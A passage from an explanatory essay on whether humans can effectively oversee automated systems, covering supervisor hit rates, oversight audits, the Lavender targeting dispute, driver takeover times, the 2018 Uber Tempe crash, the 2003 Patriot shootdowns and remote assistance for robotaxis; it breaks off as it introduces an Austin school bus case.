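Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For this supervisor, *d′* is 1.28 − (−2.05), or about 3.3. If she keeps the same sensitivity but raises her threshold until she wrongly stops only 0.2% of safe movements, her hit rate falls to about 68%.

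| Supervisor | Dangerous movements stopped, of 10 | Safe movements stopped, of 9,990 | Stops that are right | All decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 9 | About 200 | 4% | 98.0% |
| Higher threshold | About 7 | About 20 | 25% | 99.8% |
| Never intervenes | 0 | 0 | None made | 99.9% |

With each row of the table, the supervisor makes a larger share of correct decisions but protects fewer people. A company that rewarded supervisors for that share would give the highest reward to one who never pressed the button.

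*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares ways of presenting an AI system's advice and argues that two designs can produce the same overall performance while changing how much evidence people demand. Experts in the subject were affected too. An auditor therefore needs to see the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

Whether 200 wrong stops are too many depends on how much delay and damage they cause. The original supervisor makes about 22 wrong stops for each danger she averts. If each one delays one robot by 30 seconds, averting a possible crushing injury takes 11 minutes of robot time, which most people would accept. If sudden stops sometimes topple shelves, 200 could be too many. Either way, the company should set the threshold openly instead of letting irritated colleagues set it.

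### What an auditor could demand

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking a company's claims about oversight. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that the supervisor has had training, has heard of automation bias and has a stop button. This takes few resources, but a supervisor who catches no errors could still pass. The alternative is to count how many errors supervisors detect and correct while monitoring the system for a set period.

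Seeding faults is the most direct way to test whether oversight is effective. EDPS describes software for X-ray screening that inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The warehouse could similarly show its supervisor a simulated dangerous movement without sending any command to a robot. Seeding also provides enough cases to estimate the supervisor's hit rate more precisely. If she catches 9 of 10 real dangers in a week, her true hit rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 98%. If she catches 90 of 100 seeded ones, the range narrows to roughly 83% to 94%. The auditor should spread the tests over months, because a hundred faults in one week would make danger appear eleven times as common as usual and might keep her unusually alert.

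Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. That rate would be alarming if the system were often wrong, but reasonable if it were right in those cases. In the warehouse example, a perfect supervisor would allow 99.9% of movements. It is more useful to measure whether people override the machine more often when it is wrong. To do this, an auditor must independently establish the right answer for a sample of cases.

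A very short decision time can rule out a real review, because nobody can check three camera views in one second. A long time is weaker evidence that a review took place, since the supervisor may have been away from the screen. An auditor could compare a supervisor's decision times on easy and difficult cases, and should be suspicious if they never differ.

Drills can test whether the supervisor has the power to act. An inspector might stage a fault without warning and measure how long the robot takes to stop, including delays in the alert, the supervisor's response, the radio link and the brakes. The company might learn that the stop button works but the robot takes two seconds too long to stop.

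The strongest evidence would be a comparison of outcomes with and without the human supervisor. Engineers should not remove a supervisor from dangerous robots to run this test, but they can replay recorded situations in simulation with and without her interventions. They should count the injuries she causes as well as those she prevents. If the results are about the same, she is not reducing harm in those situations, however conscientious she is.

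Such tests are expensive, and Langer and colleagues warn that results from one setting may not carry over to another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the tests after it updates the software or replaces staff. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and adding experiments where its results are unclear. For machines that can injure people, it would make sense to require experiments whenever the company's safety argument depends on the overseer catching errors.

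Physical harm gives testers a clear standard, because people rarely disagree that a robot should not have hit a warehouse worker. By contrast, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it is hard to show that automation bias distorted a hiring decision when people disagree about which decision was fair. They think expert testimony is the only workable proof in such cases for now.

### Twenty seconds per target

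The most serious public dispute about nominal approval concerns software that recommended people as targets for attack. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the summary of their accounts in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, the army used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as alleged members of the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

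Lavender listed targets but did not fire weapons, and people approved the strikes. But an excerpt of the investigation in Longreads (2024) reports that, early in the war, officers could adopt its lists without having to check thoroughly why it had selected someone or examine the underlying intelligence. One source said that staff typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm that the target was male. Another officer, who handled dozens of targets a day, said, "I had zero added-value as a human ..." (*'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, Magzter's copy of the Guardian's report).

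The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It describes the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Its procedures also require a separate assessment of each strike's military advantage and expected civilian harm.

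The military and the officers disagree about what the software did, but part of their dispute arises because the military mainly describes its rules, while the officers describe what they say they did. An army can have a rule requiring independent examination and staff who don't follow it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

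A twenty-second approval could be reasonable if other analysts had already examined the evidence carefully. The reported content of the check is stronger evidence than its length that the oversight was nominal. Confirming that the target is male could catch a case in which the software had marked a woman, but it could not reveal that a man was a civilian. The reviewer would approve civilian men and fighters at the same rate, so his sensitivity to that error would be zero. More time would not have helped unless he also looked at different evidence.

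Investigators could settle much of this with records of the time reviewers spent on each target, the share they rejected, and the intelligence they opened before deciding. They could also have independent analysts re-examine a random sample of approved targets. The officers' testimony is strong evidence that some reviewers experienced their role as nominal, but it can't establish how common this was without such records.

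### Can oversight make a bad machine acceptable?

Ben Green, who researches governments' use of algorithms, thinks that oversight policies can do harm even when officials adopt them in good faith. As Sterz and colleagues report, he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found little evidence that people can perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Policymakers nevertheless treat human oversight as an answer to doubts about an algorithm, which can help to legitimise a flawed system that officials might otherwise have rejected.

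EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. Its suppliers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system with confidence. Having an expert at the end of the process made the faults seem tolerable. In the warehouse, a manager could likewise justify buying robots that often fail to detect crouching workers by saying that a supervisor will be watching.

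Defenders of oversight reply that people sometimes catch machines' errors, and that design can improve their chances. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the machine acts on it, and if there are several, a person chooses among them. This combination was more accurate on certain tasks. The result is encouraging, but the studies concerned classification, which is very different from stopping a robot that is already moving.

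Another reply is that Green attacks a misuse of oversight. EDPS says that oversight should complement a sound system, not make up for a defective one, and Article 14 is consistent with this. Green's criticism still applies where a company lowers its standards because a supervisor is watching. But his remedy is compatible with keeping overseers, since he wants institutions to produce evidence that people can do the job before relying on them. A warehouse that followed this advice would assess its robots as if nobody were watching, then credit the supervisor only with the share of dangers planted to test her that she catches.

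### Who takes the blame?

Nominal oversight can also move blame to the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Blaming the person's apparent mistake protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The warehouse supervisor could easily become a moral crumple zone, because investigators will find that her name is on the approval and that she was near the button.

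Sterz and colleagues help to show when such blame is unfair. They hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. If the supervisor could never see the blind corner, she was not an effective overseer, and blaming her would be unfair. An employer that knew about the corner and could have moved the camera would have been responsible instead.

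People may sense that their oversight is nominal when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants monitored videos of a delivery drone in ten critical situations. An apparent AI assistant left each participant with six, four, two or one of six possible actions. In the first nine rounds, people with one option made the best decisions, because the assistant always left the right action available. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, those with one option felt less responsible than the others, but the groups did not differ in how much responsibility they assigned to the assistant's developer. The participants were not trained overseers and nothing real was at stake. Still, the result suggests that overseers who feel less responsible may not think anyone else should take on more responsibility.

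People with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could add a useless second button to make overseers feel responsible without giving them more control. An overseer's sense of responsibility is therefore poor evidence of effective oversight.

One objection to Elish's idea is that it could excuse real negligence. Some overseers have a clear view, enough time and a working control, and still fail to do their job. Fear of blame may also keep people attentive. Sterz and colleagues accept that accountability can have this effect, but they note that an overseer who has to justify every override in a report may let doubtful cases pass.

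Responsibility can also be shared. After a fatal crash involving an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, US investigators criticised both the distracted safety driver and the company's arrangements for keeping drivers attentive. When a controller misses a critical alert, EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system allowed an unmanaged load of alerts, not why the controller failed to act. After an accident, the warehouse could test whether the job or the supervisor was the problem by giving several other trained supervisors the same screen and workload, with the same four hours of uneventful footage before the danger appears. If most of them also missed it, disciplining the original supervisor would not protect other workers.

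## Why do people in charge fail to intervene in time?

A person supervising a machine can have a clear view and a working stop control, intend to use it, and still act too late. Sometimes there is too little time for anyone to intervene. In other cases there is enough time, but the person is looking elsewhere or trusts the machine. This section considers time first, because attention and training can't make up for a lack of it.

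### The time budget

The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and carry out the action. If she is not at the controls herself, her command then has to travel to the machine, and the machine needs time of its own to reach a safe state. All of this must fit between the first sign of the hazard and the harm:

*notice + understand + decide + act + transmit + reach a safe state < time from first sign to harm*

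The person's time budget is the time available minus the machine's share. The steps can overlap, as when a driver starts braking before she fully understands what is in front of her, but each takes some time.

If a driver needs five seconds to take over from software driving at 29 metres a second (65 mph), the car travels 145 metres before she has control. A hazard that becomes visible three seconds ahead is only 87 metres away, so the car reaches it first. The car also needs room to stop. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about 60 metres, a distance the car covers in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. To stop in time, the driver would therefore have to start braking within 0.9 seconds of the hazard becoming visible.

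The hazard would have to be visible from about 205 metres away to leave room for a five-second takeover and a full stop. At half the speed, 88 metres would be enough.

### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time in a driving simulator. The software drives while the participant watches the road, reads or plays a game. The simulator then signals the participant to take control, and the researchers time the first steering or braking. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to nearly 20.

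People took longer to take over if they were holding a phone or another device, doing something that occupied their eyes, or if the request was only visual. They were quicker when the situation was urgent and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. This practice effect is a reason to be careful with the average, because participants in a study expect something to happen and a commuter on her two-hundredth uneventful trip does not.

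Average takeover times also conceal how long the slowest drivers need. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people to resume control in a simulator when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A deadline set at the median time would be too short for half the drivers.

Drivers need time to regain control after they put their hands back on the wheel. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. In *Sleep Inertia in Automated Driving* (2021), Wörle and colleagues let people fall asleep in a simulator and found that they took over more slowly and drove less well after waking.

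### Ten seconds in the UN rules

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers software that keeps a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. It applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The rules took effect in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties.

When the driver has to take over again, the software issues a "transition demand". It keeps driving while it waits, and it must strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver does nothing, the car begins to stop on its own, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand unless there is a severe failure.

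Ten seconds is much longer than the average of 2.7, but some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would have missed the deadline. In that case, the regulation requires the car to stop itself safely, in its lane or in a better place if it can reach one. At 29 metres a second, the car travels 290 metres in those ten seconds. Slowing at 4 metres per second squared, the most the rules normally allow, takes another 105 metres. For an event that the software knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there, which at that speed means at least 395 metres ahead.

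Regulation 157 requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a hazard appears suddenly and avoiding a collision would take braking of 5 metres per second squared or more. The car therefore handles a hazard three seconds ahead, leaving the driver only the tasks she has time for.

The rules also require the car to check that the driver is available. She must be wearing her seatbelt, and the car must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it has not detected them, it warns her, and after 15 seconds at most it demands that she take over. The car's own screens stop showing films as soon as it issues a demand, but her phone does not. If she responds only by taking hold of the wheel, the software hands over control only after confirming that she is attentive, for instance by detecting that she is looking at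 the road. This is a sensible protection against a reflex grab, but a driver can look at the road for several seconds before she understands what the traffic is doing.

### Bainbridge's ironies

A car that complies with Regulation 157 alerts the driver when she needs to take over. Many supervisors get no such warning and have to notice the problem themselves, after hours in which nothing went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is so hard to do well.

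Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people slow and unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate, which tend to be the most difficult. Operators have to step in when conditions are abnormal and the work takes more skill than usual, yet they have had little recent practice. Because they have only been watching the process, they must also work out under pressure what state it is in and what it has been doing, which they would already know if they had been controlling it by hand. Bainbridge added that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, people can hardly check those decisions in real time. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

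The evidence partly supports the claim that people lose skills when they rely on automation. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually removed the automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out what to do next and recognising failures, which are the skills a supervisor needs most.

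*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced software that points out growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain some of the drop. If the software caused it, a few months were enough to make experienced doctors worse at the task they would have to take over if the software failed.

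People lose attention much faster than they lose skill. During the Second World War, radar operators were missing submarines, and the British psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out why. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small jumps and reported the occasional double jump. His results, published in 1948, showed that they began missing noticeably more double jumps within the first half hour.

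People tend to miss more automation failures when the automation's reliability is constant and they have other tasks to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching an automated engine monitor. Participants caught roughly four in five of the monitor's failures when its reliability varied during the session, but only about one in three when it stayed constant. They caught nearly all of the failures when watching the monitor was their only task.

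That last result is evidence that people can monitor machines for a while if nothing else competes for their attention. The misses occurred when their attention was divided, as it is for a test driver with a phone or a supervisor with forty other robots.

### Believing the machine

Paying attention does not protect a person from automation bias. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. All of them had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, about 65% of responses followed the aid.

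Professionals also follow wrong automated advice, and experience only partly protects them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

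Knowing something about AI does not reliably protect people from trusting it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI were a little suspicious of it. Those who knew slightly more trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among people with the most experience. A short course on AI could therefore make military operators more likely to trust it too much.

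The students' mistake was to follow the aid when a correct instrument was in front of them; following an aid that is usually right is not in itself a bias. People in experiments like these also get far more bad advice than they would at work, and no real patient or pilot depends on their answers. On the job, higher stakes might make people more careful, but rarer errors probably make them less careful.

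### Tempe, 2018

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over if the software failed. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what Vasquez and the software did, to a fraction of a second.

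The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing 44 mph. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and finally switched to "bicycle". Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. It never identified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

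The software recognised that a collision was coming only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then waited one second before responding. Uber had programmed this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but no sound alerted her when it began. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. It would not, so the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned to slow down gradually.

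Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She had spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving on public roads that evening. One lap earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

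In tests at the site, the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g, so from 44 mph it needed about 21 metres to stop, or 1.1 seconds of travel. Applying the sum to each moment shows who could still have prevented the crash by stopping:

| Moment | Seconds to impact | Machine's share | Left for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway hazard visible three seconds ahead | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Tempe: car leaves a bend and Herzberg is in plain view | 3.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
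| Tempe: Vasquez looks up | About 1.0 | 1.1 | None |
| Tempe: the software sounds its alert | 0.2 | 1.1 | None |

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, which agrees with the second row. Vasquez therefore had time to react but was looking at something else.

Uber had nevertheless made several decisions that left safety dependent on her. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber disabled them whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize competing commands. About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second employee in each car, partly to run more cars. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the footage. In the eleven months to February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones, mostly after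 someone had reported a possible violation, so other violations probably went undetected. It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

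### Who was prosecuted

The county where Herzberg died had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to another county's attorney. That attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and sent the case back for further review (Polk, 2019). According to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020.

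Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports what each side told the court. The prosecutor said Vasquez had one job, to watch the road. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television programme played on another phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that a crash like this was bound to happen eventually once Uber had put her in the car alone.

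Both arguments have force. Uber had told its operators not to use phones, and a person who looks away for 26 seconds at a stretch is not doing the job. But the company had good reason to expect that some operators would do this, and it had removed the other safeguards that might have saved Herzberg. Vasquez was a moral crumple zone in the sense that she alone faced criminal charges for a failure with many causes, though unlike the people in the clearest examples, she could have prevented it.

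### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

More time would have helped Herzberg only if Vasquez had used it. During the invasion of Iraq, a missile crew killed two allies even though it had about a minute to decide, far longer than a driver gets.

The Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a British Tornado jet began descending towards its base. The battery's computer displayed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the crew. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired. The missile killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams (*Preventing "Fratricide"*, MIT Technology Review, 2005).

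The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's explanation. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered every such missile in the world, not just the ones Iraq had, and were so broad that a descending Tornado matched them. The jet's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not show. The battery had not received the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Most of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to headquarters and could not see the wider airspace.

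According to the Ministry of Defence, the army had trained the crew "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had covered generic threats but not how to spot a false alarm. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew believed they were firing in self-defence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

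The crew therefore had time to think but almost no independent information to check the computer against. Everything on their screen matched the computer's assessment, largely because the computer had produced it. Of the steps in the sum, they could notice, decide and act, but they couldn't finish understanding. Another minute with the same display might not have changed their minds unless the aircraft turned.

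In early April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had mistaken a jet for a ballistic missile. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that a military investigation had traced the shootdown to operators at two batteries. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young operators personally responsible.

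The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, reviewed the Patriot's whole record in that war and found that it had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate is dangerous. If the computer had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong almost a third of the time.

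The board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation and its operators' trust in the software suited a heavy missile attack, but not airspace with many friendly jets. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the identification system repaired, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it after the same weakness appeared in many exercises.

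Ding (2024) argues that the malfunction resulted from a wide gap between the army's users and the software's contractors during the Patriot's development, and that a better army culture could not have prevented it. This is compatible with the British findings, since the crew did not write the broad criteria or design the display. It also suggests a limit to the board's remedy, because giving operators more control without better information would not have given them more reason to hold fire.

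### Driver assistance on public roads

Uber's operator was a paid professional in a test car. Millions of ordinary drivers now do a similar job in cars with partial automation, which steers and brakes but depends on the driver to watch the road all the time. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on the automation were part of the probable cause of two earlier crashes, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

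In April 2024 the road safety regulator NHTSA finished an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot for which it had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it or soften the impact. For 109 crashes the regulator could work out how long the hazard had been visible. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, and for at least ten seconds in 19.

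Five seconds is nearly twice the average takeover time in the simulator studies, so most of those drivers probably had enough time to intervene but weren't paying attention. NHTSA collected data on crashes, not successful interventions, so its figures can't show how often supervision fails or whether these cars crash more than others.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls meant to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the update was enough, because some cars had crashed after receiving it. In October 2025 it began another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that the company's more advanced Full Self-Driving software had run red lights and entered the wrong lane. It also asked whether drivers had enough warning or time to respond. Even a fully attentive driver may have less than a second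 to react when a car suddenly turns into oncoming traffic.

### Do the remedies work?

Attention monitoring is the measure most directly relevant to these crashes. If a camera in the Uber car had sounded an alarm whenever the operator looked down for three seconds, it would have gone off seven times in the last three minutes before the crash. The final alarm would have come about three seconds before impact and left her 1.9 seconds to act, which is short but might have been enough. The earlier alarms might have led her to put the phone away. Uber added real-time monitoring after the crash, and the NTSB considered it a start.

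However, drivers adapt to monitoring. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2024), a US research body funded by insurers, followed 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot. They set off 3,858 attention warnings and usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel. After the first week, they let far fewer warnings escalate. They may have been paying more attention, or they may have learned how long they could ignore the car before a warning escalated. A steering wheel sensor can't show which. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is better at detecting inattention, but it can't detect when a driver is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

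Better warnings also help, but only within the time available. In the 129 takeover studies, people responded faster to sounds and vibrations than to purely visual requests. When Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with its own equipment switched on, the collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. By the earlier calculation, that leaves the person 1.4 seconds, perhaps enough for a driver with her foot over the brake but only about half the average takeover time. A warning also depends on the machine detecting the danger, and Uber's software didn't do so until 1.2 seconds before impact. If engineers make the system more sensitive, it will produce more false alarms, and people will learn to ignore its warnings.

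How much training helps depends on what it teaches. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training that used motorised dummies to imitate pedestrians stepping into the road, and had driven the route 73 times. The Patriot crew had also finished their training, which taught them to trust the computer. A more promising approach is to let people experience the machine's failures. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave some of their 24 participants practice with an aid that occasionally made a wrong diagnosis. Those people later checked its advice more thoroughly than participants who had only been told that it could fail, though some participants still followed a false recommendation. The study was small and took place in a laboratory, but it rightly tested whether people looked at the evidence before agreeing.

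Shorter shifts would probably have made no difference in Tempe. Uber required a break after at most four and a half hours of driving, and the crash happened about 39 minutes after the car reached public roads. The NTSB ruled out fatigue. If attention starts to slip within half an hour, as in Mackworth's test, cutting a shift from eight hours to six does little to help, and people would need to change tasks several times an hour. That may be practical in a control room with spare staff, but not for someone alone in a car. Uber went back to two people per car, so each can see what the other is doing, which may discourage phone use. The NTSB thought the second person had been a useful safeguard, although nobody measured how many crashes the pairs had prevented.

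The best result in the Tempe evidence came from automatic braking, which required nothing from the operator. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own system and left the braking to the operator. In Volvo's simulation, that system alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing body, repeated the crash on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the same model of car either stopped in time or slowed sharply.

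## Can one person oversee many machines from a distance?

Uber's operator sat in the one car she was supposed to watch. Robotaxi companies instead use remote workers who each help many cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Nobody could watch 43 streets at once, and Waymo does not ask its agents to do so. They wait in a pool until a car sends a question.

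Gaube and colleagues call this handover. An agent can therefore help only with problems the software has recognised. If the software misclassifies a scene with high confidence, the car drives on without sending the agents a question.

### From question to answer

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies that run driverless vehicles in the United States how they use remote staff. His office published their replies in one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). The companies have different names for the job, but its steps are similar.

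Suppose a lorry blocks a Waymo car's lane. The car's software sends a question and stays in control while it waits for an answer. Waymo's system assigns the question to an available human agent who has passed a test for that type of request. She looks at the scene and answers, perhaps by suggesting a path round the lorry. The software checks her suggestion against current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one example from Waymo, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. After the exchange, the agent is available for another question. Waymo puts the average time from question to answer at "a matter of seconds", and reports that in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the question before the agent answers.

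Motional's vehicles usually stop, or slow to a crawl, and send a plan for a remote agent to approve or change. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Remote driving is a different job. Tesla told Markey that its staff may take direct control of a robotaxi only when every other measure has failed. The car must be moving at 2 mph or less when they take over, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. This lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a narrower tool that an agent could use to move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

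### What delay does

Pictures and commands take time to cross a network. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven replies, found average one-way delays from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo's delays were about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for its centres in the Philippines. Motional's signals took 300 milliseconds to get from the vehicle to the staff and 80 to return. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures, although Tesla's staff can drive the car remotely.

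If the delay is 250 milliseconds each way, a car going 30 mph travels about 6.7 metres in the half second between capturing an image and receiving the remote operator's response, even if the operator reacts instantly. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it travels about 2.2 metres. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, which is a good reason for a low speed limit.

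For remote assistance, the person's thinking time matters more than the network. If an agent takes five seconds to read a question and study the scene, a car going 30 mph travels 67 metres before she answers. Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a vehicle in danger needs guidance. The companies reply that agents have no part in avoiding collisions and that a car without a good connection will find somewhere to stop. The companies are right about collisions, because someone who needs several seconds to respond can't prevent one from Michigan any better than from the Philippines. But a car may also need an answer to get out of other people's way, and then the worst-case delay matters most.

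### How often do staff help?

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its staff help. He had asked for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions that changed what the vehicle did. Waymo called this information a trade secret. It also argued that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of the software, which usually resolves them itself. That is a fair objection to publishing the number of sessions alone, but also publishing the share that changed what the vehicle did would address it.

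Motional did disclose what its vehicles need help with. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by March 2026 only about 6% did. The software has evidently improved at getting around such obstacles, but the percentages don't show how often a vehicle needs help. On 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices and announced that the senator was drafting a bill.

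### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. A case in Austin, Texas, a few weeks before he wrote to them, shows where that assurance is weakest. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the case and does not yet name a cause.

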